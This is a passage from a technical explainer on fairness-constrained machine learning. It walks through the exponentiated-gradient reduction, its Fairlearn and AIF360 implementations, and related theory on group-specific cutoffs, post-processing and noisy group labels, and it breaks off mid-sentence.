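The first lending example shows what mixing adds. The bank has 400 applicants in each group, and its model gives each applicant one of two scores. In group 0, 200 people have the higher score, compared with 100 in group 1. The classifier uses only the score, so there are four deterministic rules: approve the high scorers, the low scorers, everybody or nobody. Approving the high scorers, as the base model does, gives an error rate of 25% and puts group 0's selection rate 12.5 percentage points above the overall rate. Approving nobody removes the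 gap but raises the error rate to 43.75%.

Suppose the bank allows a deviation of 5 points. The best deterministic rule within that limit is to approve nobody. A lottery that uses the base model with probability 40% and otherwise refuses the applicant also stays within the limit, and its error rate is 36.25%. Every high scorer has a 40% chance of a loan. The selection rates are 20% and 10%, so the bank still fails the four-fifths rule, because a limit on the difference between rates does not limit their ratio. The example is extreme because the classifier has only one feature. With more features, the method could look for classifiers that narrow the gap with a smaller increase in error.

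### A game between classifiers and prices

In practice, the developer has only training data, so averages over the data replace the true ones. Agarwal and colleagues loosen each limit slightly, from c to ĉ, to allow for sampling error. They then combine accuracy and fairness in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(Q, \lambda) = \widehat{\text{err}}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\big(\hat\gamma_k(Q) - \hat c_k\big)$$

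Here γ̂ₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k, measured on the training data, and the nonnegative multiplier λₖ is the penalty per unit of violation.

The reduction treats the problem as a game between two players. The first player chooses the randomized classifier Q to make the Lagrangian L small. The second chooses the Lagrange multipliers, whose sum is at most B, to make L large. To do this, the second player puts positive multipliers on violated constraints and zero on constraints that hold with room to spare. Because L is linear in each player's choice, the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If B is large enough, the first player's choice at the saddle point is the most accurate randomized classifier that satisfies the constraints.

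In the lending example, a single multiplier describes the game because group 0 is above the overall rate by exactly as much as group 1 is below it. At a multiplier of 1.5, the base model has a penalized error of 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375, the same as refusing everybody. (The allowance of 5 points lowers both values equally.) The first player would always choose the base model at a lower multiplier and refusal at a slightly higher one, so it accepts a mixture of the two only at 1.5. Above 2.5, it would approve only the low scorers, because that rule puts group 0 below the overall rate and makes the penalty negative. With 40% on the base model, the gap is exactly 5 points, so the second player has nothing to gain from changing the multiplier. If the multiplier were capped below 1.5, the first player would keep choosing the base model and the gap would persist.

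### The algorithm line by line

Agarwal and colleagues find the saddle point by having the players repeat the game, a scheme that Freund and Schapire developed in 1996. The second player sets the penalties for violating the constraints with a rule called exponentiated gradient, which gives the method its name. The inputs are the training records, the constraints, the cap B, a tolerance ν and a learning rate η.

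1. Start a tally θₖ at zero for each constraint.
2. Convert the tallies into prices:

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1 + \sum_{k'} e^{\theta_{k'}}}$$

3. Train the classifier hₜ that minimizes L at these prices.
4. Average all classifiers so far into a randomized classifier Q̂ₜ, in which each round has probability 1/t, and average the prices so far into λ̂ₜ.
5. Compute how much each player could gain by departing from these averages. The second player's best departure is to put the whole cap B on the most violated constraint, or to charge nothing if all constraints hold. Finding the first player's best departure takes another training run, at the average prices. The larger of the two gains is the gap νₜ.
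6. If νₜ is at most ν, stop and return Q̂ₜ.
7. Otherwise, add η(γ̂ₖ(hₜ) − ĉₖ) to each tally and go back to step 2.

The 1 in the denominator of the formula for the Lagrange multipliers lets them add up to less than B, so they can all fall towards zero when no constraint is violated. In the first round, all the multipliers are equal, so the penalty for a group's rate being too high cancels the penalty for its being too low, and the first classifier is the base model.

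The lending example shows why the algorithm returns the average rather than the last classifier. A round with the base model adds 0.075η to the tally against group 0's high rate, because the gap is 12.5 points and the allowance is 5. A round in which the bank refuses everybody subtracts 0.05η. With a small learning rate, the multiplier stays close enough to 1.5 that the algorithm chooses only between these two classifiers. The tally then stays level in the long run only if the base model appears in 40% of rounds, which matches the best randomized classifier. The multiplier keeps moving back and forth, so the last classifier is always either the base model or the one that refuses everybody.

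### From prices to training weights

Step 3 looks like a new kind of learning problem, but it is ordinary classification with weights. In a dataset of n people in which group a has share pₐ, approving one more member of group a raises the group's selection rate by 1/(npₐ) and the overall rate by 1/n. Let λₐ be the price on group a's rate being too high minus the price on its being too low. The fairness part of L, apart from a constant, is then

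$$\sum_a \lambda_a\big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}[h(X) \mid A=a] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[h(X)]\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(X_i)\Big(\frac{\lambda_{A_i}}{p_{A_i}} - \sum_a \lambda_a\Big)$$

The right-hand side is a sum over people, so each record has its own cost for a "no" (C⁰) and for a "yes" (C¹):

$$C_i^0 = \mathbb{1}\{Y_i \ne 0\}, \qquad C_i^1 = \mathbb{1}\{Y_i \ne 1\} + \frac{\lambda_{A_i}}{p_{A_i}} - \sum_a \lambda_a$$

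The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Picking the higher-cost answer for a record instead of the lower-cost one raises a classifier's total cost by |C⁰ − C¹|. The learning algorithm can therefore use the lower-cost answer as the record's label and |C⁰ − C¹| as its weight.

Suppose two groups are the same size, with λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0. The cost of predicting "yes" then changes by 0.1/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 for group 0 and by 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for group 1.

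| Group | True outcome | Cost of "no" | Cost of "yes" | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 0 | No | 0 | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | −0.1 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 0.9 | No | 0.9 |

Mistaken approvals now count for more in group 0, and mistaken refusals count for more in group 1. The next classifier will tend to approve fewer people from group 0 and more from group 1, to the extent that it can distinguish the groups using the features.

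If the multiplier is large enough, the labels change too. If λ₀ were 1.2, the penalty for a good borrower in group 0 would be 1.2 for a "yes" and 1 for a "no", so that person would enter the training data as a "no" with weight 0.2. Defaulters in group 1 would enter as a "yes" with the same weight. The lending example's multiplier of 1.5 is also above 1, so part of the training uses labels the developer knows are false.

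For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the true outcome as well as the group:

$$C_i^1 = \mathbb{1}\{Y_i \ne 1\} + \frac{\lambda_{(A_i,Y_i)}}{p_{(A_i,Y_i)}} - \sum_a \frac{\lambda_{(a,Y_i)}}{p_{(+,Y_i)}}$$

Here p₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ is the share of all records with group a and outcome y, and p₍₊,ᵧ₎ is the share with outcome y. In the lending example, 200 of the 800 applicants are good borrowers in group 0 and 150 are good borrowers in group 1. A Lagrange multiplier of 0.1 on group 0's true positive rate raises the cost of a "yes" by 0.17 for good borrowers in group 0 and lowers it by 0.23 for those in group 1. Costs for defaulters do not change, because this multiplier applies only to people who would repay.

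The base part of the costs can also change. Agarwal and colleagues note that their results hold for any error measure that assigns each decision a cost between 0 and 1, so a lender could count a default as several times worse than rejecting an applicant who would have repaid.

### How many rounds it takes

Theorem 1 bounds the gap after t rounds:

$$\nu_t \le \frac{B\log(|K|+1)}{\eta t} + \eta\rho^2 B$$

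|K| is the number of constraints, and ρ is the largest amount by which any single classifier can miss a constraint's limit. The first term shrinks with every round. The second remains however long the algorithm runs, because prices that move in steps of size η never settle completely. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), each term falls to ν/2 or less, and the algorithm stops after at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(|K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

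rounds. The proof relies on a known property of exponentiated gradient: over many rounds, its changing prices collect almost as much as the best fixed prices would have collected in hindsight. The first player always chooses the best reply to the current prices, so neither player's average leaves much room for improvement.

For demographic parity, ρ is at most 2. With two groups, a cap of 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 2.6 billion rounds, while actual runs often take a few dozen. The bound is more useful for showing how the work grows than for predicting the number of rounds. Halving the tolerance quadruples the bound, but going from 2 groups to 200 increases it less than fourfold.

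The theorem also assumes that every training run finds the best classifier for the given weights. For many kinds of classifier, minimizing the weighted number of mistakes exactly is intractable. Standard algorithms such as logistic regression minimize a smoother substitute instead, so the formal guarantee may not strictly hold when they are used.

### What the guarantee means for a small group

Theorem 2 concerns new people from the same population. It compares the returned classifier Q̂ with Q*, the best randomized classifier that satisfies the constraints exactly. With high probability,

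$$\text{err}(\hat Q) \le \text{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu + \tilde O(n^{-\alpha})$$

$$\gamma_k(\hat Q) \le c_k + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + \sum_j |M_{k,j}|\,\tilde O(n_j^{-\alpha})$$

The exponent α is 1/2 for most common classifiers, and Õ omits constants that depend on the classifier's complexity and the chosen confidence. The term (1 + 2ν)/B comes from the cap. Breaking a constraint can reduce the error by at most 1 and adds a penalty of B per unit of violation, so with B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the excess violation on the training data is at most about one percentage point.

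The accuracy bound depends on n, the size of the whole dataset, while the fairness bound depends on nⱼ, the number of people who meet condition j. For demographic parity, nⱼ is the size of each group. In a dataset of 10,000 people, sampling error is therefore about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for the whole dataset. For equalized odds, nⱼ is even smaller. If only 10 people in that group would repay, the fairness bound for the group's true positive rate depends on those 10.

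With the constants included, the guarantee for such a group is nearly empty. The theorem requires an allowance for sampling error of at least

$$\Big(2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}\Big)\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_a}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)$$

even for the simplest possible classifiers. With δ = 0.05, which gives 80% confidence for two groups, this is 38 percentage points for a group of 100 in a dataset of 10,000. The guaranteed deviation is about twice that, so the theorem promises only that the group's selection rate will be within 77 points of the overall rate. With a hundred times as much data, the figure would be just under 8 points. These are worst-case bounds and typical results are much better. But no method avoids the underlying problem, since a selection rate measured on 100 people has a standard error of up to 5 points and a true positive rate measured on 10 people one of up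 to 16.

The theory prescribes a looser limit for smaller groups, but Agarwal and colleagues used the same limit for every constraint in their experiments. A uniform limit looks stricter for a small group, but with so few records it may partly fit the model to chance patterns in the training sample.

Small groups also make training less stable. If group 0 is 1% of the data, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.1 adds 9.9 to the loss for predicting "yes" for its members and subtracts only 0.1 for everybody else. The reduction would then label all of the group's good borrowers "no" in the training data, each with a weight of 8.9. A small change in the multiplier can therefore reverse the training labels for the whole group.

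Theorem 3 also bounds the number of rounds. To keep the optimization error comparable to the sampling error, the tolerance should shrink like n^(−α) and the cap should grow like n^α. The bound then grows like n^(4α), or n² in the usual case of α = 1/2, so ten times as much data raises it a hundredfold.

### Grid search, the deterministic alternative

Some organizations can't accept a randomized classifier, which may decide the same case differently each time. For them, Agarwal and colleagues propose grid search. The developer lists candidate sets of Lagrange multipliers, which are the weights on fairness violations, trains one classifier for each set, and picks the one with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. This works because every classifier in the optimal randomized mixture minimizes error plus weighted violations at the optimal multipliers, so training with those multipliers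 produces a deterministic classifier that also minimizes that sum.

With two groups and demographic parity, the search has a single dimension. Let δₐ be the change in the cost of a "yes" for group a. The cost formula implies that

$$p_0\,\delta_0 + p_1\,\delta_1 = 0$$

so choosing δ₀ fixes δ₁. Equalized odds needs two dimensions, one for each true outcome. With four groups, the numbers rise to three and six. At ten values per dimension, that means 1,000 classifiers for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both searches too costly.

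Without randomization, grid search can also miss the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. In the lending example, it finds the base model when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1.5 and a classifier that refuses everybody just above that, with nothing in between. Richer features give it many more classifiers to choose from, and on the test data in the 2018 experiments, grid search came very close to the full algorithm.

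### Where the sensitive attribute enters

Both the violations and the weights depend on the sensitive attribute A, so training requires it for every person in the dataset. Prediction requires it only if the developer includes it among the features. Agarwal and colleagues included it in their experiments so that their method had the same access to A as the threshold optimizer. If the developer leaves A out, the model can still use proxies for it to lower the weighted training error, because the weights differ by group. The 2018 paper left open how to achieve fairness when the training data don't record A.

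### The Fairlearn and AIF360 implementations

Fairlearn provides the algorithm as the class ExponentiatedGradient. The user supplies a learning algorithm and a constraint. According to Fairlearn's guide *Mitigations*, the available constraints include demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of the true positive rate, the false positive rate or the overall error rate. Fairlearn's threshold optimizer does not offer equality of the overall error rate. According to the guide, a mathematical guarantee on a fairness measure does not make the results fair.

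The constraint can limit either the difference between rates or their ratio, so a user who wants to apply the four-fifths rule can choose the ratio. Fairlearn also accepts control features, which restrict demographic parity to comparisons within a category. For example, an employer could require equal selection rates among applicants for the same job but not across all jobs.

Since v0.5, eps has determined only the cap B on the Lagrange multipliers, according to Fairlearn's documentation, although the same entry also describes it as the allowed constraint violation. In an earlier copy of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, the cap is 1/eps, so the default of 0.01 gives B = 100. A user who wants to allow a gap of 5 percentage points should set that limit in the constraint and leave eps unchanged.

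The code also adds a step to the 2018 algorithm that saves many rounds. From the second round on, it solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of all classifiers trained so far, then compares this mixture with the plain average. Whichever has the smaller gap becomes the round's candidate. In the lending example, this step would find the 40% lottery as soon as both classifiers existed, even if their frequencies had not yet settled. The code also reduces the learning rate when progress stalls.

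By default, Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds, even if the gap is above the tolerance, and returns the best mixture so far. The documentation guarantees that the error exceeds the best achievable error by at most twice the remaining gap, so it is worth checking the stored gap before relying on the result. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, an entry in a collection of assurance techniques, lists slow convergence, sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance, and the computation needed for repeated training among the method's limitations.

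The software randomly draws one of the stored classifiers for each prediction, so an applicant may receive a different decision on a second attempt. The developer can look up the exact probability of a "yes", and an outsider who can repeat the query can estimate it.

IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) also offers the method, but its code wraps Fairlearn's class. One version works with the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and a second wraps the first to support AIF360's own data format. Agreement between Fairlearn and AIF360 is therefore not an independent check on the algorithm.

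A worked example from AIF360 predicts high incomes in the Adult census data under equalized odds for sex and race. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.4%. The average of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 9.3 to 2.4 points for sex and from 6.8 to 2.5 points for race. The run called the learning algorithm 29 times.

By default, AIF360 removes the sensitive attribute from the training features, but the worked example switches this off. Anyone who copies the example gets a model that needs each new person's sex and race.

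*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the online documentation of several fairness toolkits and found no clear statement of which combinations of sensitive attributes the reductions in Fairlearn and AIF360 can handle. The 2018 algorithm accepts any number of groups, so a developer can define one for each combination of sex and race, but the groups are then smaller and the guarantees weaker.

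### More than two outcomes

The original algorithm covers only yes-or-no decisions. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class*, extend it to any number of classes, such as low, medium and high admission scores. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of receiving each class:

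$$P(h(X)=y_k \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=y_k) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every class } y_k$$

Equalized odds applies the same requirement among people who share a true class. The developer does not have to name a favourable class, which helps when none is obvious, but the requirement is stricter than necessary when one class clearly matters most. It also increases the number of constraints. With two groups and five classes, demographic parity needs 20 inequalities and equalized odds needs 100. The generalized algorithm can impose both criteria together, which Boubekraoui and colleagues call combined parity.

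The game works as before, but each record now has a list with one entry per class. An entry starts at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, and the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints then shift it. The class with the highest positive entry becomes the training label, and the largest absolute value in the list becomes the record's training weight.

For two classes, one label and one weight contain all the cost information. For three or more, they can lose some of it. If the right answer costs nothing, one wrong answer costs 0.1 and another costs 1, a single weight has to treat both mistakes alike. The trained classifier may then fall short of the best reply. The convergence theorem of Boubekraoui and colleagues allows for this with an extra term τ:

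$$\text{gap after } T \text{ rounds} \le O\Big(\frac{B\sqrt{\log(n+1)}}{\sqrt{T}}\Big) + \tau$$

n is the number of constraints, and τ is the largest amount by which any training run falls short of the best reply. The term τ also covers learning algorithms that minimize a substitute for the error rate, which the 2018 theorem does not cover. The theorem that uses τ does not limit its size, so more rounds cannot guarantee a good result if the learning algorithm responds badly to the weights.

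Boubekraoui and colleagues built their software on Fairlearn's code and tested it on seven datasets with three or more classes. They compared three versions, one for each criterion and one for combined parity, against plain logistic regression. In 90.5% of the comparisons, at least one version had a better balance between fairness and F1 score, a measure of predictive quality. Most of the losses in predictive quality occurred on the two datasets with the most classes.

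Results were less favourable on three datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, where plain logistic regression predicted better than the fairness-constrained models. The results also show that imposing only one fairness criterion can make a model less fair by another. On the Adult data, the original algorithm under demographic parity widened the gaps in error rates between men and women, whereas combined parity narrowed every gap that Boubekraoui and colleagues measured.

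The learning algorithm also affected the outcome. With gradient-boosted trees, the generalized method produced more of the best trade-offs than DEMV, a pre-processing method that resamples the training data, but DEMV did better with random forests. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that boosted trees can follow gradual changes in the weights, while in a random forest the same changes act more like noise.

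## Theory on accuracy and on how the two rules are related

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, retraining under a fairness constraint produces a cutoff on the probability of a positive outcome, just as the threshold optimizer does. The two rules' cutoffs can still depend on different things, which affects their accuracy and their use of proxies.

### From training costs to cutoffs

Under demographic parity, the reduction adds an adjustment dₐ to the cost of predicting "yes" for each member of group a. Let η(x) be the true probability of a positive outcome for a person with features x. A "no" costs η(x) on average, because it is a mistake whenever the outcome is positive. A "yes" costs 1 − η(x) plus the average adjustment among people with the same features. The classifier with the lowest expected cost therefore predicts "yes" when

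$$\eta(x) > \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[d_A \mid X=x]$$

Suppose two groups are the same size and the adjustments are +0.2 for group 0 and −0.2 for group 1. If the features include the group, the cutoff is 0.6 for group 0 and 0.4 for group 1. The threshold optimizer also uses a separate cutoff for each group.

If the features don't include group membership, the expected adjustment depends on q(x), the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1. The cutoff is then 0.6 − 0.2q(x), so someone with a 75% chance of being in group 1 faces a cutoff of 0.45. An applicant with a 48% chance of repaying would get a loan at that cutoff, but would be refused if their features carried no information about their group, because the cutoff would then be 0.5.

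Training therefore favors models that use proxies for the group, since a feature unrelated to repayment can still lower the penalized training error if it improves the estimate of q(x). Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, warn that this gives developers a reason to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. If the features determine the group exactly, q(x) is always 0 or 1 and the cutoffs are again 0.6 and 0.4.

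The formula also explains the tipping point in the first lending example, where the classifier used only the score. A multiplier of λ adds λ to the penalty for a "yes" in group 0 and subtracts λ in group 1. Two thirds of the high scorers belong to group 0, so their average adjustment is λ/3 and their cutoff is 0.5 + λ/6. At λ = 1.5 the cutoff equals their score of 0.75, so the base model and refusing everybody were equally good under the reduction's objective.

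Equal opportunity changes the formula because the adjustment applies only to people with a positive outcome. If the features include the group, the cutoff for group a is 1/(2 − dₐ), so adjustments of +0.2 and −0.2 give cutoffs of about 0.56 and 0.45. Equalized odds has one adjustment for each true outcome, and for moderate values the cutoff is

$$\frac{1+d_{a,0}}{2+d_{a,0}-d_{a,1}}$$

The classifiers that the reduction mixes have slightly different cutoffs. A person whose score falls between these cutoffs gets a "yes" with some probability, much as they would under the threshold optimizer.

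*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives equivalent cutoffs for a problem that trades off accuracy against fairness. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several sensitive attributes. The cutoff varies with a weighted sum of membership probabilities, and training with the right cost for each person again leads to the optimal rule.

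### The accuracy cost of leaving out the group

Lipton and colleagues prove that group-specific cutoffs are the most accurate way to limit differences in selection rates. They assume that the decision-maker knows each person's true probability p of a positive outcome, given their features and group, and that these probabilities vary continuously, so ties don't matter. Approving a person rather than refusing them changes expected accuracy by 2p − 1, so the best way to reach a given selection rate within a group is to approve the members with the highest p, which means using a cutoff. The result holds for exact demographic parity, a maximum gap between selection rates and a minimum ratio such as the four-fifths rule. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) finds the same form of rule for a limited gap.

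Their Theorem 4 compares this cutoff rule with a group-blind rule that has the same selection rate in each group. Where the two rules differ, the cutoff rule approves people above their group's cutoff, and the group-blind rule approves people below it. The group-blind rule is therefore less accurate unless the two rules make the same decisions, as they can if the features fully reveal the group.

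When features partly reveal group membership, a group-blind rule ranks people partly by which group they resemble. It can refuse a well-qualified member of the disadvantaged group whose features are typical of the other group, as happened to short-haired women in a hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues. By contrast, group-specific cutoffs never reverse the order of two people in the same group.

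The first lending example shows how much accuracy can be lost by ignoring the group. With each group's selection rate limited to within 5 percentage points of the overall rate, the best lottery that ignored the group raised the error rate from 25% to 36.25%. If the bank can use the group, it can instead randomly refuse 60 of the 200 high scorers in group 0. The selection rates become 35% and 25%, which meets the limit. The bank loses 45 good borrowers and avoids 15 defaults, so it makes 30 more mistakes among 800 applicants, and the error rate is 28.75%. Ignoring the group therefore triples the increase in the error rate, from 3.75 to 11.25 points.

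The multiplier also triples, from 0.5 to 1.5. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) shows that this difference can become much larger. Under equal opportunity with an allowed gap of α, the multiplier stays below a constant for every α if the rule uses the group, but can grow in proportion to 1/α if it doesn't. A large multiplier also magnifies errors in estimating group membership, so a group-blind rule may have little predictive value left under a strict limit.

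Hou and Zhang also give an algorithm that adjusts a finished model, with or without access to the group at decision time. It guarantees that the fairness limit holds for finite samples by enforcing a stricter limit on the data. With the constants in their proof, which they did not try to make tight, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points in true positive rates would take about 57 million good borrowers from each group.

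All these comparisons are about which inputs a rule may use. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume complete knowledge of the probabilities and don't directly apply to equal opportunity. They also don't show that adjusting a finished model is as good as retraining it when the model's score is imperfect.

### When adjusting a finished model loses accuracy

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the adjustment leaves a model no more accurate than guessing. Half of all people have a positive outcome. The sensitive attribute A matches the outcome for, say, 95% of people, and one other feature, X, matches it for 90%. Among people with the same outcome, X and A are unrelated.

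A yes-or-no model trained only for accuracy copies A and ignores X. Everyone in a group then gets the same decision, so an adjustment that uses only this decision and A cannot separate good candidates from bad ones within a group. The adjustment can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a "yes", which has an accuracy of 50%. A model that copied X would also satisfy equalized odds, with an accuracy of 90%.

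The assumption that separates this result from the positive theorems is that the finished model outputs the true probability of a positive outcome, given all the features and the group. In the example, that ideal score has four values:

| Group | X | Probability of a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 32.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% |

A cutoff of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 selects exactly the people with X = 1. The threshold optimizer therefore reaches 90% accuracy if it receives the score, in line with Hardt and colleagues' optimality theorem. The base model's single cutoff of 50% discarded the information in X. Fairlearn's older default, which adjusts yes-or-no predictions, can lose information in the same way.

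A score is not enough if the model is too restricted. Woodworth and colleagues consider linear models that minimize squared error but can use only a few features. A model limited to one feature again picks A, so its score is the same for everyone in a group. After the adjustment, its squared error is 0.25, the same as for a constant prediction of 50%, while a model based on X would achieve 0.09. A tight limit on the total size of the weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, can cause the same failure. The reduction avoids this failure because its unfairness penalty affects which feature the model picks.

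Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove a general version for yes-or-no models. Adjusting such a model is equivalent to training under equalized odds with the added restriction that, within each group, people who received the same original decision have the same chance of a final "yes", whatever their true outcome. With the same loss and the same family of classifiers, training without this restriction can therefore never do worse. Tang and Zhang note that this doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because an ideal score contains more information than a decision.

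These results compare the best possible rules, and the loss in a particular case may be small. Woodworth and colleagues prove that removing the gaps in true and false positive rates from a yes-or-no classifier adds at most α to its error rate, where α is the larger of the two gaps. In the lending example with the yes-or-no model, the larger gap was 20 points and the adjustment lowered accuracy by 5 points. In their counterexample the gap is 100 points, so the bound does not rule out any increase in error.

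This suggests combining the two approaches. Woodworth and colleagues propose training a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then adjusting its decisions on the other half. With training alone, the fairness gap on new people can grow with the complexity of the classifier family. The adjustment sets only four probabilities, so it is much less likely to fit noise. The amount of data needed for the fairness guarantee then depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome rather than on the model's complexity. However, the final rule needs A at decision time.

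Training under the constraint can also be computationally hard. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, under a standard complexity assumption, matching the best linear classifier with equal error rates takes exponential time in the worst case. They therefore suggest a weaker criterion that restricts only the correlations between score, group and outcome. For linear models with squared error, adjusting the best unconstrained model after training gives the best model that meets this criterion.

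### When equalized odds is attainable

A deterministic classifier often cannot satisfy equalized odds exactly. If a sample contains two good borrowers from one group and three from the other, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the smaller group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the larger. The two rates match only if the bank approves all of the good borrowers or none.

Tang and Zhang show that more data do not remove the problem. Even in a full population, a deterministic classifier satisfies equalized odds only if the feature combinations it accepts have the same total probability in every group, both among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative outcomes. This condition is easy to meet if the features are unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome, as X was in the counterexample, but otherwise it usually holds only by coincidence.

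Randomization solves this when the base model is informative within each group. Tang and Zhang prove that some informative randomized rule then satisfies equalized odds. The model that copies A is 95% accurate overall, but it is uninformative within each group, so adjusting it produces only constant or purely random decisions.

The distinction between deterministic and randomized rules is less sharp if a feature is continuous. A bank could use the last digits of an applicant's income instead of a coin toss. The same applicant would then always get the same decision, but the reason for it would be just as arbitrary.

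### Noisy group labels

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study what happens if a developer fits the threshold optimizer to data with some wrong group labels, but the finished rule receives correct ones. For example, an employer might fit the rule to records with guessed genders but ask new applicants for theirs.

In the lending example with the yes-or-no model, the true positive rates are 80% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and the false positive rate is 20% in both. Suppose a random 20% of people in the fitting data have the wrong group label. The true positive rates then appear to be 76% and 64%, so the optimizer corrects for a gap of 12 points instead of 20. When the bank applies the rule to people's true groups, a gap of 7.1 points remains. Accuracy is 71.8%, between the base model's 75% and the 70% that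 exact equalized odds would give. If half the labels were wrong, the groups would look identical and the optimizer would leave the model unchanged.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that fitting the adjustment with noisy group labels never widens either gap in error rates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, labelling errors must be unrelated to the base model's decision. Second, for each outcome, the two groups' labelling error rates must add up to no more than 100%, with neither reaching 100%. If either condition fails, the adjustment can make the model less fair. On the Adult census data, the gaps grew sharply when labelling errors occurred only among people for whom the base model was wrong.

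Awasthi and colleagues also tested guessed labels on 1,885 survey records about drug use. A classifier predicted gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, fitting the adjustment with these guesses still reduced the gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. The error rate rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, compared with 35.2% with the true genders. For cannabis, the gap among non-users widened from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample.

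If the group labels were also wrong at decision time, the gap in the lending example would be 11.4 points instead of 7.1, because some members of each group would get the other group's treatment. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) addresses this case when people have randomized their labels to protect their privacy. The base model does not use these labels, so the developer can estimate its error rates for the true groups. A modified linear program then chooses probabilities that satisfy equalized odds for the true groups, even though the final rule uses the noisy labels.

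### Post-processing without the attribute

A developer can also adjust a finished model without needing the sensitive attribute A at decision time. Menon and Williamson train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group from the same features. They then apply a cutoff to the first model's prediction that depends on the second model's estimated probability of group membership. The developer can change the balance between accuracy and fairness without retraining either model. On German credit data, with age over 25 as the sensitive attribute, this approach was generally competitive with a method that constrains training.

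Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, learn the correction directly. They keep the base model and add a term that depends on all the features:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

Training T minimizes a penalty for unfairness plus a penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs. Only the unfairness penalty requires people's sensitive attributes, and only during training.

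For generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, they prove that this gives the same result as training a new model with the same fairness penalty. The average prediction loss of such a model has the form F(θ) − θ·G, where θ is the vector of weights and G summarizes the training data. The base model's weights θ_b minimize this loss, so the gradient of F at θ_b equals G. For the measure of distance that Țifrea and colleagues use, it follows that

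$$D_F(\theta,\theta_b) = F(\theta)-F(\theta_b)-\nabla F(\theta_b)\cdot(\theta-\theta_b) = \text{loss}(\theta)-\text{loss}(\theta_b)$$

Staying close to the base model is therefore the same as keeping the prediction loss low. The proof covers methods that add a fairness penalty to the training loss, but not the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

The correction can also use information that the base model ignored. In Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, T could bring X back in. The accuracy loss there came from limiting the adjustment to the model's output and the group, not from making it after training. The timing of the intervention and the use of the attribute are separate choices:

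| | Final rule needs A | Final rule does not need A |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a finished model | Threshold optimizer | FRAPPÉ; Menon and Williamson's combination of two models |
| Changes training | Reduction with A among the features | Reduction without A among the features |

In experiments, FRAPPÉ matched the accuracy-fairness trade-off of three in-processing methods, even though T was only a linear model. It did better than in-processing when few people's sensitive attributes were known. When Țifrea and colleagues kept the attribute for only 0.1% of the Adult training records, in-processing did little or no better than a naive rule that randomly replaces some of the base model's decisions with the favourable one. The in-processing model had fitted the fairness penalty to chance patterns in the few records that included the attribute. FRAPPÉ could still learn its base model from the full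 dataset, so the small sample affected only the correction.

Țifrea and colleagues also examined the correction T learned on COMPAS, the dataset of US defendants. T was strongly correlated with race, and also with features that help predict reoffending, such as the number of prior offences. The correlation with race is to be expected from the cutoff formula, because the best correction without A depends on the estimated probability of group membership.

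## Theory on what each model can reveal about group membership

Both methods constrain a model's decisions, so what an observer can learn about a person's group depends on what else they see, such as the score behind a decision, further decisions on the same case, or the model's internal values.

### One decision

An observer who sees a single decision and knows nothing else about the person has only a limited advantage over guessing. Aalmoes and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6.1 that the best possible balanced accuracy is

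$$\tfrac12\big(1+|s_0-s_1|\big)$$

where sₐ is the selection rate of group a. The proof has to check only four strategies. Always guessing group 0 and always guessing group 1 both give 50%. Guessing group 1 after a "yes" and group 0 after a "no" gives

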